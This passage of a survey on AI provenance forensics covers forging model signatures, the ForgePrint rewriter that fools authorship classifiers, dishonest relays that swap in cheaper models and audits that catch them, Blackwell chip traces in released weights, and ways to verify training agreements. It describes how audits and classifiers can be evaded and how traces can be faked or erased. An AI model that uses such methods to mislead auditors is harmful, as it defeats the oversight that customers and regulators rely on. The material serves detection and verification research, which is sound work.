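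Still, the obstacles are money, engineering and the risk that the provider will notice, since few customers request log-probabilities for millions of prompts. These obstacles would stop a small company, but probably not a government or a large AI developer. "Forgery-resistant" is a fair description if it means resistant to forgery by ordinary customers.

### Where the signature gives no protection

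Cryptographers want the forger's work to grow exponentially. Adding one bit to a secret key doubles the number of keys a forger has to try, so a designer can easily make the search too long for any computer. With an ellipse, doubling the model's hidden size multiplies the API charges by only about eight and the fitting work by 64. Finlayson and colleagues also cannot rule out a shortcut that produces new points without finding the whole ellipse.

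A thief who has stolen $W$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ can forge the signature without difficulty, because putting any vector of length 1 through the last layer gives a valid output. Anyone who downloads an open model can do the same, so the signature can only protect models whose weights remain secret.

Finlayson and colleagues propose that providers deposit their ellipses with a trusted third party. The third party could then settle a dispute in which a user presents a harmful answer and the provider denies that its model wrote it. They compare this to a message authentication code, a cryptographic tag that sender and receiver compute from a shared secret. In both systems, anyone who can check a message can also forge one, so a provider could accuse the third party of leaking the secret or making up the evidence.

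A user could also cheat without finding the ellipse, by splicing saved genuine outputs into a conversation that never happened. Each list of log-probabilities would still pass, but the provider could compare the lists with a record of everything its model had produced, if it kept one. Alternatively, the verifier could check whether each list fits the words before it, because log-probabilities reveal a lot about the preceding text.

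Most users never see log-probabilities. When the research appeared, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that gave access to them, and only for a few models and through workarounds. The signature is also easy to remove, because any change to the last layer or the returned numbers can move an output off the ellipse.

### Rewriting text in another model's style

Without a watermark or log-probabilities, an investigator must rely on style. GhostPrint imitated style by fine-tuning a weak model. In *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead left the original model unchanged and passed its output through a rewriter.

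The attackers asked Gemini, Claude, Grok and GPT to summarise the same documents and compared the style of the summaries. For each pair of models, they used the differences to write instructions for making one sound like the other. Making GPT sound like Gemini, for example, might involve adding words such as "this" and "also" or splitting long sentences. The attackers trained their own classifier and kept only the instructions that made it more likely to attribute a summary to the target model. A model with 26 billion weights then followed the instructions to write several versions of each summary, and the classifier ranked them.

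The final rewriter, ForgePrint, has only 4 billion weights. After it was trained to copy the highest-ranked versions, it fooled the test classifiers 45% of the time on news. Training it to prefer the best versions over the worst raised this rate to 64%. The last stage trained it on its own attempts, using a judge that put factual accuracy above resemblance to the target, and raised the rate to 70.2%.

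Averaged over news, scientific papers, chat conversations and how-to articles, classifiers attributed text to the chosen model 60.8% of the time with ForgePrint and 33.1% with the best earlier method. On news, the best earlier method was a general style rewriter, which reached 39.3%. These rates come from four types of classifier that the attackers never queried, trained on different documents.

Hiding the true source was easier than imitating a particular one. ForgePrint hid it in 85.7% of cases, and every method compared did so in at least 61%. Of the four possible answers, three count as hiding the source and only one as imitating the target. The best earlier method was about 10 points behind ForgePrint at hiding the source but 28 points behind at imitation, so a study that measured only hiding would have understated the difference between them.

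Claude was the hardest of the four models to imitate. The classifiers accepted 40% of the imitations of Claude, compared with 64 to 70% for the other three. The rate for Claude ranged from 5% on scientific papers to 70% on news. Adding the open model Gemma to the classifiers' possible answers cut ForgePrint's success on news from 70% to 41%. The attackers then trained ForgePrint on Gemma's own summaries, and it passed these off as the work of a chosen commercial model 68% of the time.

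On unaltered text, the classifiers were right 85.9% of the time. If they spread their mistakes evenly, they would name any particular wrong model about 4.7% of the time, for a likelihood ratio of about 18. Against a seller who puts every answer through ForgePrint, the ratio falls to 1.4 (0.859 / 0.608), which is almost no evidence. The classifiers had trained only on unaltered summaries, so training them on rewritten ones might reverse some of that drop.

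### Models that pick up each other's style

A model can also take on another's style without anyone deliberately forging it. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) studied relays, which are businesses that resell access to commercial models. A dishonest relay could send the first four turns of a conversation to the model the customer paid for and the rest to a cheaper one. Customers resend the whole conversation with each new message, so later turns cost the most. In an eight-turn conversation, turns five to eight accounted for 79% of the input tokens, and switching after the fourth turn cut the bill by 52 to 61%.

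The substitute reads the earlier answers and starts to imitate them. Tian set a classifier's threshold so that it would wrongly flag about 5% of the genuine model's replies, then measured how often the classifier detected a substitute. In the first three rows of the table, the substitute replaces Claude Sonnet 5.5, and in the last two it replaces OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

| Substitute | Detected in its own conversation | Detected after taking over |
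|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87% | 54% |
| MiniMax M3 | 97% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98% | 92% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97% | 94% |

The loss is large for Sonnet and small for Sol, at least with this classifier. With a weaker classifier, the loss was large for both. Training the classifier on conversations that had passed from one model to another raised detection of DeepSeek posing as Sonnet from 72 to 83%, but did not improve detection of MiniMax, which was not in the training data.

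Tian traced the effect to style. When a substitute model took over a conversation, the classifier's odds in favour of the earlier model rose by a factor of about 680 on average across ten pairs of models. The shift was much smaller when another model had first reworded the earlier answers. When a third model had rewritten them in its own style, the substitute's answers shifted towards that third model. Copied phrases could not explain this, because only 1.3% of DeepSeek's eight-token sequences appeared in the earlier conversation and ignoring them made no difference.

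An auditor could instead try to identify a model by asking it selected questions. Asking its name is unreliable, since DeepSeek called itself ChatGPT in 64% of fresh conversations. Asking for a coin flip or a random number worked well for detecting substitutes, even after a switch, because each model tends to give particular answers. But those tendencies change during a long conversation. Gemma's "random" digit was 3 in 94% of fresh conversations and 7 in 77% of long ones. An auditor who had collected reference answers in fresh conversations would have mistaken the genuine Sonnet for a substitute in 28% of long conversations, and the genuine Gemma in all of them.

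Model Equality Testing was the hardest of three tests for GhostPrint to fool. But with references from fresh conversations, it rejected the honest model in 55 to 100% of trials for all nine models that Tian examined. It may therefore seem strong against forgers partly because it is sensitive to any change in circumstances. Random-number questions are also easy to spot. A simple classifier recognised 98% of the probes in several common families, so a relay could send those to the genuine model and everything else to the cheap one.

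### Comparing answers to the same conversation

Tian's remedy, Lineup, gives the genuine model the same history. At each turn under audit, the auditor sends the whole conversation so far to the official service several times, usually four, and scores how much each answer and the relay's reply resemble the claimed model's style. If the relay is honest, all five answers come from the same model in the same situation, so the relay's reply is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With $m$ reference answers, $b$ of which score below the relay's reply, and a random number $V$ between 0 and 1,

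$$u = \frac{b + V}{m + 1}$$

For an honest relay, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, however good the scoring method is. A small value means the reply looks less like the claimed model than the model's own answers do.

One turn cannot settle much. Even if the reply comes last of five, $u$ is somewhere between 0 and 0.2, so it falls below 0.05 only a quarter of the time. The auditor therefore combines several turns with Fisher's statistic:

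$$-2\sum_t \ln u_t$$

Over four turns, an honest relay's statistic exceeds 15.5 only 5% of the time. If the reply comes last every time and $u$ is 0.1 on each turn, the statistic is 18.4 and the relay fails. If $u$ is instead 0.5 on one of those turns, the statistic is 15.2 and the relay just passes.

Tian tested this on Sonnet and Sol with six pairings of claimed model and substitute. After four audited turns, Lineup wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest conversations and correctly flagged 81% of those with a substitute. The 16 reference answers cost about $0.45 for Sonnet. A failed audit has a likelihood ratio of only about 14, so one failure is weak grounds for accusing a relay. Two failures in separate conversations would raise the ratio to about 200 if the errors are independent. A variant that compares many features of the answers' style together flagged every substitute, with a false-positive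 rate of 5%.

The auditor has to collect the references close in time to the replies, because providers keep adjusting their services. In an earlier run, Tian collected them two to four days after the replies, and Lineup rejected 3 of 24 honest Sonnet conversations. The auditor also needs access to the official model and must use the same settings as the relay.

Tian also tested a relay that knew the scoring method, generated eight replies with the cheap model and returned the one that looked most genuine. In trials with open models, this cut detection from 90% to 78%, while the many-feature variant still caught every substitute. Having a small model rewrite each reply in the style of the genuine model's earlier answers helped the relay less than choosing among eight. The rewriter was not specially trained for the task, though, and Yuan and colleagues' results suggest a trained one could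 be considerably more convincing.

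## Released weights are read for the chips that created them (November 2026)

An open model's weights hold some evidence of the machines that made it. A chatbot's answers can help to show which model wrote them, but they reveal little about those machines. On 12 November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. In six Chinese models from four companies, he found traces of the way Nvidia's Blackwell chips set a model's starting weights. Blackwell chips need a US licence for export to China. Earlier models from the same companies match Hopper, Nvidia's previous generation.

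| Model | Developer | Released | Matching chips | Developer's last model to match Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | April 2026 | B200 or B300 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | June 2026 | B200 or B300 | MiniMax-M2.7, April 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 |
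| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | October 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | Ling-3.0-flash, August 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro | Moonshot AI | November 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 |

The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched Hopper.

Part of this had already been alleged. The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* described a project using several thousand Blackwell chips. Ferreira (2026) reported in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* that the US government said Moonshot had bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds. Neither claim came with technical evidence that an outsider could check, whereas DePue's evidence is in files that anyone can download.

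### How the chip decides where each number goes

Before training, a program fills the weights with numbers that look random. PyTorch, a widely used program for building models, uses a generator called Philox to calculate them from a single starting number, the seed. The same seed always gives the same numbers, so engineers can repeat an experiment.

A graphics chip divides this job among threads, which are small workers running in parallel, and each thread produces its own series of numbers. As Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, explains, filling a large array uses 2,048 threads for each of the chip's processor cores (Nvidia calls them streaming multiprocessors). The total therefore depends on the chip:

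| Chip | Processor cores | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper H100 SXM, H200 and H800 | 132 | 270,336 |
| Blackwell B200 and B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| Blackwell GB200 and GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

The threads fill the array in turn. Each puts its first number in one position, and when every thread has done so, they all move along and put down their second numbers. With $N$ threads, and counting everything from zero, the number at position $p$ comes from

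$$\text{thread } (p \bmod N), \quad \text{draw } \lfloor p/N \rfloor$$

The first thread's second number therefore lands at position 270,336 on a Hopper chip, 303,104 on a B200 and 311,296 on a GB200. Any two of these layouts agree only while every thread is on its first number. If a Hopper chip and a B200 each fill an array of 500 million weights from the same seed, the arrays match in the first 270,336 positions, or about 0.05% of the array, and differ everywhere else.

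An array smaller than the number of threads uses only the first number from each thread, so it comes out the same on all of these chips. The evidence therefore has to come from a model's large arrays.

### Why training leaves some starting values in place

Training changes a weight only when the weight affects the model's errors. A language model has a row of weights for every token in its vocabulary, but some tokens never occur in the training data, such as those the developer reserved for later use. The gradient for such a row is zero at every step, so months of training can leave it almost exactly as the chip first wrote it.

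Most weights do change, but the final value is still the starting value plus everything that training added. If the additions have little to do with the starting value, a faint correlation remains. Nobody could see it in a single weight, but it becomes very clear across millions of them. When two sets of $n$ numbers are unrelated, the correlation between them typically differs from zero by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the strength of a match in standard deviations, or sigma, is roughly

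$$\text{sigma} \approx r\sqrt{n}$$

where $r$ is the measured correlation. A correlation of only 0.01 across 24 million weights gives 49 sigma. A perfect correlation across 1.9 million untouched values gives about 1,385. These happen to be the two ends of the range that DePue reports for the strongest match in each of the six models, though his matches need not have had these particular sizes.

The camera test finds the faint PRNU in the same way, by combining the evidence from millions of pixels.

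### Searching for the seed

The developers did not publish their seeds, so Unemployment Labs tried about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout. With that many attempts, some will match well by chance. The highest of $n$ random draws from a bell curve tends to be near $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ standard deviations above the mean, which is 7.7 for 6 trillion draws. DePue similarly expects the best accidental match to reach about 8 sigma. A peak that high counts as a match in the camera test, but here it would not be evidence of a match.

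The weakest individual test he reports reached 20 sigma. If the bell curve holds that far out, the chance of even one such result arising by accident in 6 trillion attempts is less than 1 in $10^{75}$. It may not hold, since false matches between cameras turned out to be about a thousand times as common as a similar calculation predicted. But the chance would still be negligible even if the error here were a trillion times larger than that.

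Owen describes a more direct check, in which the researchers found the best combination on one part of the weights and then tested it, unchanged, on weights they had held out of the search. A combination that had won by luck would score close to zero on the held-out weights.

A tiny probability of coincidence is not evidence against deliberate imitation, for the reasons given in the first section. It also does not rule out a mistake about how the software behaves. Checking for such a mistake requires models whose history is known.

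### Known models and real chips

DePue found 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and his results agreed with the disclosure every time. One was Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra. Its technical report lists the GB200 for one phase of training, and its weights match a chip with 152 cores.

Zero errors in 24 trials is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 12%, a much weaker guarantee than the sigmas suggest. More cases would be hard to find. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform in May 2026 and found that hardware choices vary widely and are seldom disclosed.

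The best evidence comes from regenerating the starting weights on real chips, as described in *В 6 китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (Darth Sahara, 2026). For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the researchers selected 469 rows of weights, and a B300 reproduced 445 of them bit for bit. Another 16 were highly correlated, and training had partly changed the remaining eight. An H100, a Hopper chip, reproduced none of the rows. For the older DeepSeek-V3, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed. A rented GB200 also reproduced all 13 rows that had survived in Kimi K3.

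It is very hard to see how hundreds of rows could match to the last bit unless DePue had found the right seed and layout. This rules out coincidence for V4-Flash and K3. The evidence for the other four models comes from the statistical search and is still strong.

DePue put checking code and samples of the weights online, so other people can repeat part of the work. On 16 November, Antipov (2026) wrote in *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* that there was no independent confirmation of all the findings yet. Darth Sahara's account, published the day after the report, contains no reply from any of the four companies.

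### Another chip that produces the same layout

The trace records the number of threads, and chips other than Blackwell can run the same number. The researchers found one alternative, AMD's MI300X, which an operator can configure to use 148 or 152 of its processing units. When they tried this, the MI300X produced the same layouts as the Nvidia chips.

The researchers told the two apart using a calculation that Nvidia's and AMD's chips round slightly differently, which makes some starting values differ slightly. Owen reports that they found 377 values in V4-Flash for which the two chips produce different results. The published weights matched Nvidia's version in 363 of these and AMD's in none.

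This rules out AMD for V4-Flash, but the same test was inconclusive for the other five models, possibly because differences that small survive only where training has left a value unchanged. For those models DePue has to rely on plausibility. He considers AMD very unlikely, since a laboratory would have had to set up a whole cluster of AMD chips in an unusual way for no obvious benefit, and US rules also restrict the export of the MI300X to China. A laboratory that had done this would still have been using restricted chips.

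### From creating a model to training it

The chip fills in the starting weights in a tiny fraction of the time that training takes, and a developer could do that on one machine and train on another. DePue's report presents the trace as support for the view that Blackwell chips did the training, "without proving" it. But in his announcement, which PC Format's *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026) reproduces, he claims "conclusive forensic evidence" that the companies built their newest models on Blackwell. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* also presents a finding about starting weights as one about training.

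Still, it is reasonable to infer the training hardware from the chips that created the starting weights, because a training program normally creates them at startup on the machines it is about to use. The 24 known cases support this, since the starting values matched the hardware the developers disclosed each time. Those developers had nothing to hide, however, and a company that did might behave differently.

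Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code, which appeared six weeks before K3, consists mostly of weights from the Hopper period, but a small part matches the B200 or B300. Moonshot may have added a new component to an old model. An examiner who had looked only at that small part would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the rest.

A model also inherits the trace of the model it was trained from. Kimi K3.1-Pro starts from the same seed as K3, and DePue thinks it may be K3 with further training. If a small company fine-tunes K3 on ordinary hardware, its model will also match the GB200, even if the company has never used one. Before accusing anyone, an examiner should therefore check whether the model derives from someone else's, using tests like those for comparing weights.

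If each model did train on the chips attributed to it, its size and the amount of training data give a rough idea of how many chips were used. DePue multiplied the number of weights active for each token by the number of training tokens and by six, then divided by the number of operations one chip can perform in two to three months at 35% of its top speed (six to eight weeks for V4-Flash). His best estimates range from 500 to 600 chips for MiniMax-M3 to 2,000 to 3,000 for Kimi K3. The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 for DeepSeek-V3, which is encouraging because DeepSeek disclosed 2,048. However, the full range for K3 is 1,000 to 8,000.

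The weights contain no information about where the chips were or who owned them. Chinese companies can rent Blackwell systems in other countries, so even a conclusive match would not show that anyone had smuggled a chip or broken an export rule. To answer those questions, investigators need shipping records, contracts or intelligence of the sort Ferreira describes.

### How the trace differs from a camera's

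PRNU is unique to a single sensor, and no manufacturer could make a second one to match it. The starting-value trace comes from a seed, the software and the thread count. Every B200 with the same settings produces the same numbers, and so does every B300. Among Hopper chips, DePue can distinguish an H100 from an H800, a version Nvidia made for the Chinese market, only by relying on the developer's disclosures.

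A closer comparison is the demosaicking pattern, which camera examiners remove because all cameras of one model share it. Examiners of released weights have only a shared pattern as evidence.

The seed is more specific. Two models with the same seed, layout and surviving values probably share an origin, as K3 and K3.1-Pro seem to. But programmers often choose simple seeds such as 42, and two unrelated developers who used the same seed, software and chip type could start with identical numbers in arrays of the same size. A shared seed is good evidence of a shared origin only if the seed is unusual or the trained parts of the models also match.

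### Rounding differences reveal how an output was computed

The small difference in arithmetic between Nvidia and AMD chips is one of several such traces. Rounding also makes a sum depend on the order in which its parts are added, which is why honest reruns of training can differ. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. But adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A language model performs billions of such additions for every token, and their order depends on the chip and the software.

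Engineers tend to treat the resulting variation as noise. Naci Cankaya, in *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature*, ran models in dozens of setups and found that in nearly every case a fixed setup gave the same result each time, to the last bit. Results differed consistently between setups. An inspector who has a data centre's outputs could therefore rerun the work on the declared setup and check whether the last digits match.

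Cankaya could detect a different attention algorithm or quantization method even when the check ran on a different type of chip. On identical hardware, Cankaya could also detect a new version of Nvidia's software libraries, a change in how many texts the model was writing at once, or the splitting of individual layers across several chips. Changing how many prompts the model read at once, or putting successive groups of layers on separate chips, made no difference, so an operator could do either without the inspector noticing.

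An inspector could also make the opposite mistake and take an innocent difference, such as a change in the order of requests, for a sign of undeclared hardware. In *Where Greedy Evaluation Noise Comes From*, Ronan (2026) studied Qwen3 models on Blackwell chips, set to pick the most probable token every time, which should always give the same answer. The answers could still vary, and Ronan traced the variation to the order of the requests, the cache of compiled code, the individual device and the state of the server. An inspector would need to control all four to avoid this mistake.

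Reading this trace takes much more cooperation than reading the one in the starting weights, because the inspector has to know the inputs, the model and the exact setup, and usually needs the same kind of chip. But the trace comes from the computation itself, so it could provide evidence about work done long after the starting weights were written.

### Imitation and erasure once the method is public

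A forger can compute the starting-value trace from public software and a few whole numbers instead of estimating it, because any machine that does the same arithmetic in the same order gets the same values. A copy therefore need not contain the kind of leftover noise that the triangle test finds. The AMD experiment is an example, although its rounding exposed it in V4-Flash.

The developer would also lose little by disguising the random starting numbers. One set is about as good as another, so the disguised model should work just as well, unlike a weak model posing as a strong one. Changing the trace after training would be harder, since faint remains of the starting values run through the whole model and heavy changes to the weights could damage it. The 24 known cases cannot show how often either kind of disguise would succeed, because they test only whether the method agrees with honest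 disclosures.

Developers who cheat will probably fake a Hopper trace or leave no trace at all. Suppose that from now on one in ten developers who start a model on Blackwell chips disguises it as a Hopper model, and always succeeds. By the formula in the first section, a Hopper match then has a likelihood ratio of at most 10, whether it reaches 20 sigma or 1,000. The absence of a trace would be even weaker evidence. DePue found no Nvidia pattern in Meituan's LongCat-2.0, which is consistent with the company's statement that it trained the model on specialised non-Nvidia AI chips, but unfamiliar software or deliberate erasure could produce the same result.

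It would help a little if developers committed to their seeds before training, as Choi and colleagues proposed, because an examiner would then have one seed to check instead of a vast number. But the number of threads would still show only how the program had divided the work. To establish which machine did the work, someone would have to watch the machine, or the chip would have to sign its own record.

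These worries apply much less to the six models in DePue's report. Their developers released them before he published the method, and would not have wanted to fake a match with Blackwell. Someone at one of the companies could have worked out the same idea earlier, since PyTorch's code is public, but would have had good reason to remove the trace. A rival could not easily have framed the companies, because they published the weights themselves. Outsiders have had copies since the releases, so they could show the difference if a company now replaced its files with altered ones.

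## What compute and weight-security governance asks of provenance evidence (2025 to 2026)

Governments and companies want provenance evidence to trace stolen weights, find out which models a developer built on, enforce limits on chip exports and verify an agreement on training. How much a fingerprint must prove, who is likely to forge it and how much harm a mistake would do all depend on its use. The Blackwell traces, for example, give officials good reason to question four companies, but a penalty would require evidence of where the chips were and how the companies got them.

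### Tracing stolen weights

A thief has the complete weights and can test disguises in private, while the owner may see only a suspect service's answers. The thief's best disguise is probably to transplant an open model's fingerprint into the stolen model, so that it looks like a descendant of the open one. The owner can also cheat by preparing a false claim against a competitor.

During an investigation, missing a theft is usually worse than losing a few days of work to a false lead, because the thief may still have access to the owner's network. Once the owner sues or a government imposes sanctions, a false accusation becomes the worse mistake. No test can trace a model that the thief runs only in private.

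Prevention therefore matters more here than tracing. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that runs AI in hardware-isolated environments, released a draft standard called the Weight Custody Manifest, for developers who have to install their weights on customers' machines. It relies on attestation, in which a chip uses a key traceable to its manufacturer to sign a statement about the software it is running. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the exchange. The weights arrive encrypted, and the customer's machine asks a "key broker" for the decryption key. The broker replies with a single-use challenge. The machine returns signed evidence that ties together the challenge, a hash of its software and a temporary encryption key. If the signatures are valid and the developer has approved that software, the broker encrypts the decryption key so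 that only the machine that produced the evidence can read it, which prevents another machine from obtaining the key by passing that evidence on.

Imran Siddique of OPAQUE ran the public demonstration for the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (2026), using synthetic evidence instead of real chips. The broker released a placeholder key when the software's hash was on the approved list and withheld it when the hash had changed. The standard's 91 automated checks also passed, but they use made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on GPUs. Siddique calls them a self-test, not an independent certification. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers.

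Even on real hardware, attestation would leave two gaps. Siddique points out that it doesn't stop approved software from exporting the weights if the software has a function for doing so. And an attacker who has extracted a chip's signing key can produce signatures as valid as the chip's own. Pogorelec notes that researchers have documented physical attacks on such chips. The manifest can make theft harder, but an investigator cannot use it to determine whether a suspicious model is stolen. A broker's log of which machines received the key might narrow down where a leak began.

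### Finding out what an open model was built from

In a joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. One group of its recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running".

The likely forger is a publisher whose customers or government would object to the model's real parent. It has the weights of its own model and of any open model it wants to imitate, and often has a copy of the test. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) lists false claims of provenance as a pressing problem for libraries of open models.

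For a buyer, missing a parent model usually does more harm than a false match, provided that a match leads only to questions for the supplier. A missed parent may have passed on a backdoor, while asking a question takes little effort. If a match led to an automatic ban, a false match would do more harm, because replacing a model can take months of work by the committees' estimate.

In April 2026, Cisco released the Model Provenance Kit, a free tool that compares two models' architecture, tokenizers (which split text into tokens) and weights to verify a model's lineage (Help Net Security, *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*, 2026). Cisco likens it to a DNA test and says buyers need one because publishers can fake a model's documentation.

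In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried the kit on Nvidia's Nemotron models. Nvidia has documented that it built some of them on Alibaba's Qwen, some on Meta's Llama and some on its own weights. For each of 37 Nemotron models, the researchers found the 15 most similar models in a catalogue of 184 and counted how many were Qwen models. The company VAIL made the same count for 46 Nemotron models, using a fingerprint based on outputs and the 100 nearest models in a catalogue of 1,159.

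| Source of the Nemotron models' weights | Qwen share of nearest models, Cisco: average (range) | Qwen share of nearest models, VAIL: average (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% (7 to 33%) | 28.1% (0 to 54%) |
| Nvidia | 11.9% (7 to 33%) | 20.4% (1 to 38%) |
| Llama | 0% (0%) | 3.9% (0 to 18%) |
| Share expected from the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

The averages follow the documented order in both catalogues, and chance would produce an ordering this clear only about once or twice in 100,000 tries. This is good evidence that a parent's traces survive further training and renaming. But the ranges overlap too much to classify a single model. In Cisco's catalogue, models built on Qwen and models built on Nvidia's own weights both had between one and five Qwen models among their nearest 15. An examiner who suspects a particular parent would do better to compare the model with that parent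 directly.

VAIL's figure for the models with Nvidia's own weights is also higher than expected from its catalogue. These models may have picked up some of Qwen's behaviour without any of its weights, because Nvidia has used Qwen models to write training data, but Chang and colleagues could not rule out other explanations.

In a joint advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. They allege, for example, that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Comparing the two models' weights would probably not reveal this, because distillation doesn't involve copying weights. The agencies advise American companies to watch for suspicious accounts and traffic, and records from that monitoring would be much better evidence than a similar writing style.

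Cisco requires strong evidence to declare that one model derives from another: official documentation that names the parent and the method, verification of the checkpoints, or an authoritative third-party analysis. Similar weights alone are not enough.

### Enforcing chip export rules

The likely forger here is the developer, who controls the weights before training begins. Since November 2026, the developer has also been able to read how the test works.

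A false accusation would probably do more harm here than a missed violation. Unemployment Labs estimates that the largest of the clusters behind the Chinese models would cost $150 million to $200 million. Missing a cluster that size would matter, but officials have other ways to find it, such as shipping and financial records. Sanctions against an innocent company could do lasting damage and provoke retaliation. It therefore makes sense to use a Blackwell match to decide whose records to examine, and to base any penalty on the records.

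### Verifying an agreement on training

If rival governments agreed to limits on AI training, the forger could be a state working with all its companies. Cankaya makes this assumption in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. This forger would own the chips and the building that houses them, and could practise its attacks on a replica of the monitoring system.

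Missed violations and false accusations would both be very harmful. A missed violation could give the cheating party a strategic advantage, and Cankaya warns that the agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every technical fault as a deliberate breach.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) concluded in the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about computation in data centres, but could after about five years of serious effort. Their scheme needs monitoring hardware in the data centres and a separate data centre, checked by both sides, where inspectors can run tests without seeing confidential data. Designs published in 2026 describe how the parts might fit together.

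*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting a device on every cable that connects a cluster of AI chips to the outside world. The device hashes all the data going in and out. These hashes are the "fingerprints" of the title, and they identify exact data instead of measuring resemblance. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the operator stores the data. If the inspector later asks about a record, the operator has to produce data that match the hash the inspector already holds.

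The operator and the inspector each worry that the other will abuse the device. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspector, so the operator can confirm that no secrets are leaking. To stop the operator from smuggling out results, the device overwrites spare fields in the data packets and evens out their timing. Both sides supply the random numbers for this, and each commits to a number before seeing the other's, so neither can choose the outcome.

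Nobody has built the device yet, though the researchers think a small team could make a demonstration version in a few months. Storage could be a burden, since a single 100-gigabit-per-second link could carry up to 1,080 terabytes a day. The design aims to stop the results of secret work from leaving the cluster through the monitored cables, but it does not prevent the work itself or address data centres that a government has not declared.

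**Random re-computation** starts once the hashes are fixed, when the inspector chooses some records at random. In Cankaya's design, the operator loads the matching data into an isolated facility, which reruns the work and reports only what the two sides have agreed to disclose. The operator does not know which records the inspector will choose, so all of them have to be genuine.

Cankaya argues that inspectors do not need to catch every violation. A government that wants to cheat in secret will be deterred if

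$$\text{chance of detection} \times \text{cost of being caught} > \text{expected gain}$$

Suppose one in every million workloads breaks the rules and the inspector checks a million a day, a number in line with Cankaya's expectations. The chance of catching at least one violation on the first day is $1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}$, or about 63%, and it rises to 99.9% within a week. If hardware faults also make one honest workload in a million fail the check, the inspector would get, on average, one alarm a day from cheating and one from faults, and could not tell them apart by counting. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to measure the usual rate of false alarms before the system goes into service, and to agree on a series of investigations that ends by attributing each alarm to error or malice.

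**Hardware attestation.** Cankaya would use signing keys and tamper-evident seals only as extra protection, because relying on them would mean trusting chips that the other side might have altered. Several different devices would repeat the critical calculations and compare results, and guards and cameras would protect the equipment. The Weight Custody Manifest is much less strict, but it is meant for a software company and its customer, who are not usually adversaries.

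**Proofs that reveal nothing else.** A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without disclosing the data behind it. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), propose using such proofs to check training. Like the earlier proof-of-training-data, their protocol has the developer commit before it starts:

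$$h = H\big(H(\text{training plan}) \,\|\, R(\text{data}) \,\|\, R(w_0)\big)$$

Here $w_0$ is the set of starting weights, and $R$ is a Merkle root. To compute a Merkle root, a program hashes every item, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left. The developer can prove that an example belongs to a dataset of a billion by supplying about 30 hashes, without revealing the other examples.

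During training, the developer also publishes hashes of the model's intermediate results at every step. A developer could invent consistent results for training that never happened, so devices on the cables between machines independently record hashes of the traffic. After the developer's record is frozen, the auditor picks steps at random. The developer reruns them and proves that the declared plan, data and weights produce both sets of hashes.

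Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the protocol would add 2 to 10% to the cost of a $100 million training run. Most of that comes from making the chips add numbers in a fixed order, so that reruns match to the last bit. This slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2% in their test on a model with 7 billion weights, but they have not measured the cost of the whole system. They expect a working prototype to take about three years. It would cover only the main phase of training, not reinforcement learning, and only models that use all their weights for every token. The protocol could not yet verify models like DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which use only some of their weights for each token.

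### The six questions applied

The table applies the questions from camera forensics to each use. "Shown" means published results support the answer, "argued" means only reasoning supports it, and "untested" means nobody has published a relevant test.

| Question | Stolen weights | Parents of an open model | Chip export rules | Agreement on training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
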